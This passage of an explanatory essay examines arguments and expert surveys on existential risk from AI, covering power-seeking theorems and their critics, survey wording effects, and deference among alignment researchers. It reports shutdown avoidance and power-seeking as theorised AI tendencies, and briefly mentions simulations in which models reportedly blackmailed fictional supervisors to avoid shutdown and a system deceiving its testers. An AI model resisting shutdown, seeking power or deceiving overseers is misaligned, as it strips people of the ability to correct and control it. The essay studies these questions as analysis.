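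The general theorem covers much larger environments. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of an environment, and one part contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent can do in the other. For any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the part containing the copy as favour the other part. In the small model, a alone is the copy of shutdown, and b and c are the extra options.

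The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best course of action, but real systems don't always find it. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorem to many agents that choose badly. Suppose the agent in the small model looks at two of the four states at random and picks the better one. Averaged over all 24 reward functions, it is equally likely to end up in each state, so it still avoids shutdown three quarters of the time. The same is true of an agent that seeks the lowest reward. Turner and Tadepalli call these agents retargetable, which means roughly that changing the rewards can change where the agent ends up. An agent that shuts down regardless of its rewards is not retargetable, so their result doesn't apply to it.

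### Thorstad's challenges

The philosopher David Thorstad does not dispute the proofs. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to using them as evidence that AI threatens humanity, and he reworks the case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
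- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue it so far that, if they succeed, they will permanently disempower humanity.

An argument for existential risk needs the last of the three claims, but Thorstad objects that the theorems establish something else. He calls this challenge *premise shifting*. Money, for example, would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. In the formula above, power is only the ability to obtain whatever the agent values, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek it.

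Defenders of the theorem can reply that an agent that avoids shutdown is harder to correct, whatever it wants. Thorstad accepts that this matters if a system is already trying to disempower people, because they could not easily stop it. But the theorem does not show that a system would try to disempower people. In 2021, Turner and colleagues suggested that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they called this a conjecture.

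Thorstad's challenge of *designer neutrality* is that the theorems count reward functions as if nobody had chosen among them. Developers try to choose good ones. Suppose they succeed with probability s in making shutdown the agent's best option when they want it to be, and otherwise its rewards are in random order. In the small model, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then

P(avoids shutdown) = (1 − s) × 0.75

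This is 75 per cent if s is 0, but 7.5 per cent if s is 0.9. With 99 other end states instead of three, the second figure would rise only to 9.9 per cent. The result depends mostly on s, which the theorem does not determine. A risk of 7.5 per cent would still be alarming in a system capable of disempowering humanity, so a critic of the theorem has not shown that such systems would be safe.

Thorstad (2026) makes a related point about what he calls the *motivational inertness* of rearranged values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we list many other crimes he could commit against her, most rearrangements of his values will favour a crime, but the longer list doesn't make him more likely to commit one. This is right about him, but we know a lot about how people come to have decent values and less about how AI systems acquire theirs. Treating every arrangement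 as equally likely is an assumption about training that the theorem does not support, though it may tempt someone who knows almost nothing about how training shapes a system's goals.

Thorstad tests *threat durability*, whether a danger would survive simple fixes, by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. With nine such end states in place of shutdown, the small model has 12 end states in total, and three quarters of reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Anyone who trusts the counting argument should therefore expect a large enough Dreamland to solve the problem. More plausibly, a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

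A defender could count only outcomes that differ in ways an agent is likely to care about. Shutdown would then count as one outcome, however many states the model used to represent it, and staying on would lead to many. This is reasonable, but it requires a theory of what agents care about, which the theorem does not provide.

His other two challenges concern the modelled agents. The *wise fool* problem is that an agent is supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but the theorem represents it with simple tools from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. *Amorality* is the charge that many of the modelled agents lack moral understanding or motivation. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours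 to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is good evidence of moral understanding, but weaker evidence of how a more powerful system would behave, since a system can know what people think is wrong without caring about it. Thorstad acknowledges this difference between understanding and motivation. He says that anyone who expects superintelligent systems to lack moral motivation must argue for it, but surely so must anyone who expects them to have it.

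*Instrumental Divergence*, a newer formal paper by J. Dmitri Gallow, examines what follows from assuming very little about an agent's desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that only a few tendencies are common to a wide range of agents, such as keeping options open, preserving their present goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering humanity could *reduce* an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

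An older theorem has a similar gap. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe, one of which contains humanity. Suppose nothing that happens in the human region can change the agent's total utility by more than 10 units. If the agent can take resources from that region without using up any of its own, and gain 11 units by spending them elsewhere, its best plan is to take them. The theorem is correct, but the result depends on how much the agent cares about the human region. If its designers make it care enough, it will move resources into that region instead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that human preferences are too complicated for an independent agent to satisfy by accident. Thorstad points out that their theorems don't show this, though it may well be true.

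### Turner's own verdict

Turner has since sharply criticized how people use his theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he says he "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving power-seeking theorems, and in a footnote he calls both papers "irrelevant counting arguments". He has also said that he is proud of the 2021 paper and thinks it was well written within its scope.

Turner now thinks he misunderstood reward. In common training methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. A system trained this way may behave in ways that earn reward without *wanting* reward, just as a dog trained with biscuits may come to like fetching sticks. Turner therefore rejects inferring a trained system's aims from what is true of most reward functions.

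Turner also quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against predicting the results of training by counting the functions that fit the training data. A network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a sample of sums could give any of about 20,000 answers to each sum outside the sample. Almost every function that fits the sample gets nearly all the other sums wrong, so someone counting functions would predict that the network will fail on new sums. But trained networks can learn to add, because training strongly favours some functions over others, and a simple count doesn't account for this.

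Several people objected in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. One pointed out that researchers design reinforcement learning algorithms to increase reward, even if nobody can prove that the algorithms find the best policy. The commenter argued that if a perfectly trained system would be dangerous, it would be strange to rely on errors in training to make it safe. Others noted that some systems search ahead for actions with high reward, and that developers were already going beyond the training methods Turner had in mind.

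Turner had excluded systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own. When asked about training such systems for a long time on a wide range of tasks, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea, though not obviously a disaster. His retraction therefore applies to an inference from the theorems, and he still worries about some kinds of AI.

### How a theorem lends credit to an argument

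In both cases, people trusted an argument partly because the theorem it cited was well supported. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were eminent, their theorem has stood for decades, and economists rely on it. These facts give a reader excellent reason to believe the theorem, but they aren't evidence that an AI system's preferences will be complete. Similarly, Turner's 2022 paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but its acceptance there doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce every goal.

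A sound proof may add little to a non-expert's confidence in an argument that cites a theorem. Suppose he is 99 per cent sure that the theorem is true. If it is true, he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that people cite it accurately, and if they do, a 40 per cent chance that its conditions hold for real systems. The probability that the argument works is then 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 32 per cent. A machine-checked proof could raise the 99 per cent to nearly 100, but the result would still be about 32 per cent. If an expert on AI systems raised the 40 per cent to 60, the result would rise to about 48 per cent.

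A careful non-expert could have made progress on both sets of theorems without checking a proof. He could have asked someone who cited a coherence theorem to point to the sentence about dominated strategies. Most of these theorems contain no such sentence, and looking for it in the complete class theorem would have led him to that theorem's assumption of completeness. He could also have asked which assumption was hardest to satisfy and who had tested it on a real system. For the power-seeking papers, he needed only to read the passages that apply the theorems to real AI. Turner and colleagues wrote "we conjecture" in 2021, and in 2022 Turner and Tadepalli introduced their remarks about trained agents as speculation.

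Finding a gap in a proof does not show that its conclusion is false. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives three reasons to expect superhuman AI systems to pursue goals, and coherence arguments are only one of them. The others are that goal-directed systems would be economically valuable and that training might produce them by accident. A reply to *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* similarly defends the informal argument that AI systems would seek power because more resources help agents achieve their goals. It points out that people expected unsupported objects to fall long before anyone had a mathematical theory of gravity.

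The comparison is too generous, because people had seen countless objects fall, but nobody has seen a superintelligent system do anything. Still, an argument can be good without a theorem. If the non-expert thought the conclusion 30 per cent likely on other grounds, learning that the theorem doesn't prove what people cited it for should bring him back to 30 per cent, not to zero.

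## Whether AI experts agree about risk and alignment

A non-expert can set the theorems aside and ask what AI experts think. Researchers have surveyed thousands of them since 2016, and the answers vary widely with the kind of expert and the wording of the question.

### Who counts as an expert

Several groups have some claim to be the relevant experts. Machine-learning researchers know how to build and train AI systems. Alignment researchers specialise in what would happen if a system became more capable than people, whereas most machine-learning researchers do not. Superforecasters have exceptional forecasting records on other subjects, and employees of the leading AI companies see new systems before anyone else.

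The figures below show roughly how much the choice matters. Most come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. It reports a 2023 survey by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts and summarises the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The 2024 figure comes from a newer AI Impacts survey, which the Hungarian news site Portfolio describes in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports the opinions of an audience at Harvard.

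| Group | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | Same | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% |
| General existential risk experts, 2022 | Same | 4.75% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | AI ever causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2024 | Same | 10% |
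| Audience before a Harvard event on the subject | Nearly the same | 40–60% |

AI Impacts asked about disempowerment as well as extinction and set no date, so its figures should be higher than the tournament's. But everyone in the tournament answered the same question, and the existential risk experts' median was still more than twelve times the superforecasters'.

The Harvard audience chose to spend an evening on AI and extinction, which probably explains much of its alarm. Experts also choose their subjects, and people who think the danger is small have less reason to become existential risk experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

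Nobody seems to have surveyed the staff of the leading AI companies in a comparable way, but individuals volunteered estimates in September and October 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning about extinction. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50 per cent with no date in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers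 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. These estimates concern different events over different periods, so averaging them would make no sense, and we cannot tell from them what quieter colleagues think.

Mayo-Wilson's models support listening to the people closest to the evidence, presumably alignment researchers, but nobody knows whether alignment researchers reach the truth as reliably as the specialists in his models. A non-expert's choice of which of these groups to trust partly determines which answer they accept.

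### How wording moves the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. It gave each of them, at random, one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

- How likely are future AI advances to cause it? Of 1,321 researchers, 47 per cent answered at least 10 per cent, and the median was 5 per cent.
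- How likely is human inability to control future advanced AI systems to cause it? Of 661 researchers, 51 per cent answered at least 10 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent.
- How likely are future AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years? Of 655 researchers, 41 per cent answered at least 10 per cent, and the median was 5 per cent.

Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a higher median estimate than those asked about any AI catastrophe. The group's answers were therefore inconsistent, although no individual's were, since each researcher saw only one version of the question. Perhaps naming a specific danger makes it easier to imagine.

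The doubling from 5 to 10 per cent overstates the difference in opinion. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 per cent until half of the respondents answer 10 or more, and then jump to 10. Here a difference of four percentage points in the share of worried researchers was enough to double the median.

Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of progress. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. They also found that researchers who estimated the probability for given years put a 50 per cent chance for tasks 34 years away, while those who estimated the year for given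 probabilities put it 17 years away.

AI Impacts collected the answers to its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question, the median doubled again, from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3. Across all three versions, the share of researchers who answered at least 10 per cent rose from about 46.5 to 51 per cent, so only a few researchers in a hundred again account for the doubling. AI Impacts thinks that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample.

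Critics suspect that surveys of AI experts about risk attract people who are already worried or make respondents worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts framed its question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that 95 per cent of the people who began the 2023 survey finished it, and that half of them considered everyday harms such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction.

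AI Impacts' best evidence comes from researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent, so campaigners can't have produced the result by signing up in large numbers. But this also weakens the result as expert testimony, because if people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as people who have, the answer may depend little on what they know. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It claims only, and correctly, that they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

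Researchers may also express worry about existential risk when asked about it but not raise it unprompted. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. Someone can think a disaster 10 per cent likely and still worry more about something else, though one might expect a little more than 3 per cent to name it as their main concern.

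A median also hides how far apart the answers are. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) notes that the middle 90 per cent of replies to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. Someone who consulted several chatbots could easily conclude that there was a consensus. But the models have probably learned from the same published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to experts, researchers, forecasters or polls, so their agreement adds little to the surveys.

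### Whether experts know the theory

A machine-learning researcher may have an opinion about AI risk without knowing the arguments for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. About 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract states that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which makes the gap look wider than his results do.)

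His respondents also rated statements from 1, for strong disagreement, to 5, for strong agreement. The average ratings differed by occupation:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
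| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The groups disagree sharply about the off switch but only slightly about self-preservation, which is closer to the claim the power-seeking theorems were meant to support. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about whether people could contain AGI and whether anyone will build it soon.

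The figures for safety researchers deserve little weight. All the averages are exact sevenths, which suggests that they come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so even if they all agreed, that would be weak evidence.

Field suspects that sceptics are often just unfamiliar with the literature. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Field had some respondents read a short explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and others a short news story that never mentioned extinction.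 Opinions barely changed in either group. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one would expect opinions to have shifted at least somewhat.

### What happens when the two sides talk

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts on the subject, gave a median probability of 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. They exchanged arguments at length and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither side moved much towards the other.

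The best of the events they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years. The concerned group put the chance at 40 per cent and the sceptics put it at 30. The sceptics also thought AI could be dangerous, but they mostly seem to have expected the world to change more slowly.

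If so, the speed of AI progress is one of the few parts of the dispute on which experts can build up a record, and their recent forecasts appear too low. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the starting point as 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, and the model's result was close to the level that all three groups had forecast for December. Another 2026 report from the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially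 underestimating progress.

Experts have not always erred in that direction. AI Impacts' respondents moved their forecast for when machines would match people at every task from 2060 to 2047 and then to 2042, but Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 narrower milestones with those made in 2016, and 15 had moved later. A forecaster who is wrong about the speed of progress may also still be right about the danger. The record is mainly evidence against confidence that there is plenty of time.

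### A panel that worked towards agreement

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, designed to help a group of experts find out where they agree. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 risks from AI and explained their ratings. Between rounds they could see one another's answers and reasons, and change their own.

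The panel estimated that, if organisations and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If people took pragmatic precautions, the panel still put five risks above 10 per cent and all 24 above 5 per cent.

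These probabilities include catastrophes far smaller than extinction. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina did more financial damage than that. The 18 risks also overlap heavily, because an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Their probabilities therefore cannot be added together or combined as if the risks were independent. If they were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what the panel believed, not as measured frequencies.

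The panellists agreed less about which risks mattered most. Each could name three main concerns, so random choices would have put each risk on 12.5 per cent of their lists. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that weapons and cyberattacks came top with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 and disinformation with 22.1. Even after three rounds of reading one another's reasons, nearly three quarters of the panel left the most popular concern off their lists.

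The experts saw each other's ratings after the first round, so their later answers are not independent, although anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous name. The first-round ratings are a better measure of how far the experts agreed on their own.

### Agreement about what to do

Experts agree more about priorities than about what will happen. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 72 per cent of researchers wanted more AI safety research, up from 49 per cent in 2016. They were split almost evenly on which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 34 per cent choosing faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current speed.

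The Singapore Consensus of 2025 records agreement about which research is worth doing, not about how likely disaster is. More than 100 contributors from 11 countries set out research on how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones and keep control of them once people are using them. People can support that list whether they think disaster is likely or think it unlikely but worth insuring against. Signing it doesn't commit them to a view about whether the research will succeed.

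The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to a statement about the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was also a leading contributor to the Singapore Consensus. The report covers dangers ranging from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control, and acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. It also cites AI Impacts' 2023 survey and Field's, so treating the report and the surveys as separate evidence of what experts think would count some opinions twice.

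On the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, Bengio distinguished what is known from what people can plausibly extrapolate. For example, we can know that an AI system deceived its testers in a particular experiment, but it is an extrapolation, however plausible, that a much more capable system would deceive its makers and get away with it. A legislator who hears that an international panel of experts supports a claim should ask whether the panel considers it known or extrapolated.

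### Whether there is anything definite to agree on

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote about belief dependence), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu see a deeper problem than a lack of agreement. They argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the case for AI catastrophe has no fixed, testable body of claims for anyone to assess. They say that different writers give different arguments, and a critic who answers one is told that the real argument is another. They also object that the theory is compatible with anything we might observe before a catastrophe. If today's systems misbehave, that confirms the theory, and if they behave well, they may only be waiting for a chance to misbehave. All three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives.

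Defenders of the theory can reply that few sciences have a single agreed text, and that researchers can test some of the individual claims, for example by simulating a shutdown to see whether a model resists. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models reportedly tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid shutdown. The theory deserves some credit for expecting such behaviour, which people once dismissed as science fiction.

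Another reply is that nobody can test a prediction of human extinction in advance. But engineers assess the chance of accidents that have never happened, by studying parts of the system that could fail. The opposite prediction, that people will keep control of machines far more capable than themselves, is just as hard to test before such machines exist.

These are good replies to the charge that the theory is worthless, but they don't answer the point about consensus. Experts can only agree on a stated claim. Two researchers who both answer "10 per cent" may be thinking of entirely different disasters and find each other's reasons unconvincing. The experiments help only if someone says beforehand which results would count against the theory. Otherwise, when a model threatens a fictional supervisor, a skeptic and a believer can both take the result as support for their own view.

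### Which claims pass

None of the claims in these surveys reaches Vickers's threshold of 95 per cent. The closest is the claim that AI's power to spread false information deserves substantial or extreme concern, which 86 per cent of researchers supported in 2023 and 83 per cent in 2024. Large majorities agree that catastrophic risk deserves researchers' attention and that society should do more safety research, but these are also judgments about priorities, so more evidence alone would not settle them.

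The more theoretical claims do much worse:

- That AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad had the support of 51 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024.
- That advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control had the support of 51 per cent of Field's.
- That we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly had the support of 35 per cent of Field's.

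In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about eleven traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043. The median researcher gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. This doesn't show a consensus for or against the theory, since the replies varied widely and many researchers thought such behaviour quite possible.

Miller's conditions partly explain the difficulty. AI researchers come from many countries, which adds diversity, but only about one in ten of those AI Impacts contacted were women. Nor do researchers clearly share standards of evidence. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*. Three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, others called the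 evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and others thought too little was known for any estimate. Because they disagree about whether the risk can be estimated at all, we can't yet say they have weighed the same evidence.

Many of the claims that matter most to AI safety theory don't appear in these surveys. None included questions about whether advanced systems will have complete preferences, whether training tends to produce lasting goals, or whether any existing method would keep a superintelligent system under control. The Future of Life Institute's signatories want scientific consensus to be a condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence. A legislature that adopted this condition would first have to commission a survey and decide who should receive it.

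## How alignment researchers rely on one another and who checks their claims

A survey of alignment researchers' opinions doesn't show how many of them worked out their opinions for themselves. If Sanders asked 20 of them when AI will outperform people at most jobs, and 15 gave roughly the same date, all 15 might have reached it independently, or 14 might be repeating one person's estimate. Experimental results raise a similar problem, because hundreds of people may repeat a company's claim that its new model is safe when only the company has run the tests.

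### How a cascade starts

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains how people who reason well can still end up repeating one another. Suppose researchers decide in turn whether a new alignment method is worth pursuing. As in the earlier cascade example, they see one another's choices but not the reasons for them, and each person's private evidence is right 70 per cent of the time.

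Ann goes first and follows her own evidence. Bob goes second and follows his, since it is as good as hers. If they make the same choice, Carol should copy them whatever her own evidence shows, and so should Dan and everyone after him. If Ann and Bob disagree, Carol learns nothing overall from their choices, so she is in the same position Ann was in.

Each time the process starts, there are three possibilities for the first two people:

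- Both right: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- Both wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- One right, one wrong: 0.42

P(the cascade is wrong) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.155

The chance that ten people decide without starting a cascade is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3 per cent. Once a cascade has started, the chance that it is wrong stays at about 15 per cent, however many people join it. If people tossed a coin when the evidence was balanced, that chance would be about 25 per cent, because Bob's choice would then be weaker evidence of what he knew. But if everyone could see everyone else's evidence, a large group would almost certainly find the right answer.

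A small, closely connected field is vulnerable to cascades because everyone sees the same early choices. If the same researchers worked in five large groups that could not see one another's choices, each group would start its own cascade, and a majority of the groups would be correct about 97 per cent of the time.

A respected leader can make a field's consensus less reliable. Suppose Ann gives her opinion first, and her evidence is right 71 per cent of the time while everyone else's is right 70 per cent of the time. Bob should copy Ann even when his own evidence disagrees, and so should everyone after him, so the whole field will be wrong whenever Ann is, which is 29 per cent of the time. According to the Talmud, judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which prevents junior judges from copying senior ones.

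Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades are also fragile. One new piece of public evidence, no stronger than a single researcher's private evidence, can make people consult their own evidence again.

The model requires coarse choices, such as which laboratory to join. If people announce exact probabilities, others can often work out what each person's evidence added, and the group goes on learning. The model therefore fits AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability) less well, because they are usually given as dates or probabilities. The main danger with timelines is double counting, as when Charlie counted Adam's opinion about the oak twice.

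Alignment researchers share many sources. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a single community that sustains itself through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper gives the example of an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and then reads safety papers on the same forums. A thousand people with that history would have much less independent evidence among them than a thousand people who had studied the subject separately.

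The field is growing, which could bring in more independent judgment. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But new researchers add independent judgment only if they do more than learn their mentors' opinions.

### Whom people defer to

Clarke (2022) warned in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that few people who discuss timelines have formed their own view. He suspected that they were treating one another's views as independent when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. Ten was only an illustrative number, but he tried to find out who these people might be.

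In October 2022 Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, asked users of two forums popular with AI safety researchers whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. They received 91 responses. The two most common answers were the respondent's own impression and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy. Clarke and McCaffary thought that some of these people's views were highly correlated, so they also tried counting Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as one source.

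This fits Clarke's suspicion, but anyone could respond, and the respondents may not represent the field. They may also have overstated their independence, since the community admires independent thinking. In *Did people say why they deferred to these people?*, a comment on the results, one reader admits that a view that felt like their own came largely from forecasts by Cotra and Kokotajlo. The reader would have given those forecasts less weight if they had been new.

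No later survey seems to have repeated the question, but one from February 2026 shows how much the field's leaders agree on other questions. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports the answers of 59 people who attended a private summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving was 2033, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 2031 and 2036. They agreed far less about the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent and a median of 25 per cent.

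A critic called the exercise an echo chamber. He said the organisers had invited people partly for their views, asked them to read memos by prominent members of the community, polled them and then presented the results as what leaders in AI safety think. The memos promoted work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos.

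The wide range of answers about extinction suggests that the group does not simply repeat one opinion. Its agreement about dates is harder to interpret, because the survey had no question about how respondents arrived at them. They could have reached similar dates separately, since they follow the same technical news, or they could have copied one another.

### Separating impressions from beliefs

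A person can reduce double counting by reporting their own impression separately from their overall belief, which also reflects other people's views. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning points to 2045, but she moves to 2036 because she respects Cotra and Kokotajlo. A listener who has already counted those two should use 2045, but if she reports only 2036, he will count them again. In the cascade model, if Carol copied Ann and Bob but told Dan what her own evidence showed, the group would keep learning.

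Clarke also asks people to name whoever they defer to. He suggests they might say that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most, or that they have no view of their own and don't know whom to trust. They might also say that they put their own numbers into Cotra's forecasting model after half an hour's thought and have not examined its assumptions. Some people already do something similar. A contributor to *Broad timelines* gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five, then adds that deferring to other experts would not lengthen these forecasts by much.

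These habits take little effort, but they depend on people knowing where their views came from. The reader who had absorbed Cotra's dates could have sincerely reported them as a personal impression.

Karnofsky's practice is more demanding. In what he calls a minimal-trust investigation, he checks one claim while relying on other people as little as possible. He has done this for the evidence that insecticide-treated bed nets prevent deaths from malaria. Nobody has time to check many claims so thoroughly, but a few checks can help a person decide whose other claims to accept. Suppose one source is wrong about 5 per cent of its claims and another about 30 per cent. Five claims chosen at random would all pass checking 77 per cent of the time for the first source, but only 17 per cent of the time for the second. Five successful checks therefore multiply the odds that a source is the more reliable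 one by about 4.6.

The claims chosen for checking should include some difficult ones, because a careless source could get the easy ones right. A checker who publishes the results can also help others, as Thornley did when he looked up the coherence theorems.

### When newcomers should defer

A newcomer usually does better by following the field. In the cascade model, a late arrival who copies the others is right about 84 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent if she relies on her own evidence. A beginner whose own evidence is right 55 per cent of the time gains more by copying, and others lose little by not hearing her opinion. Deferring also lets her start useful work before she has settled every question behind it, and a group can coordinate more easily when its members don't each insist on their own plan.

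An alignment researcher won't become an expert by copying other people's answers, because she gets less practice at forming judgments and finding out where they fail. If she follows the wrong people, she may not learn enough to notice. Others may also mistake her repetition for her own judgment.

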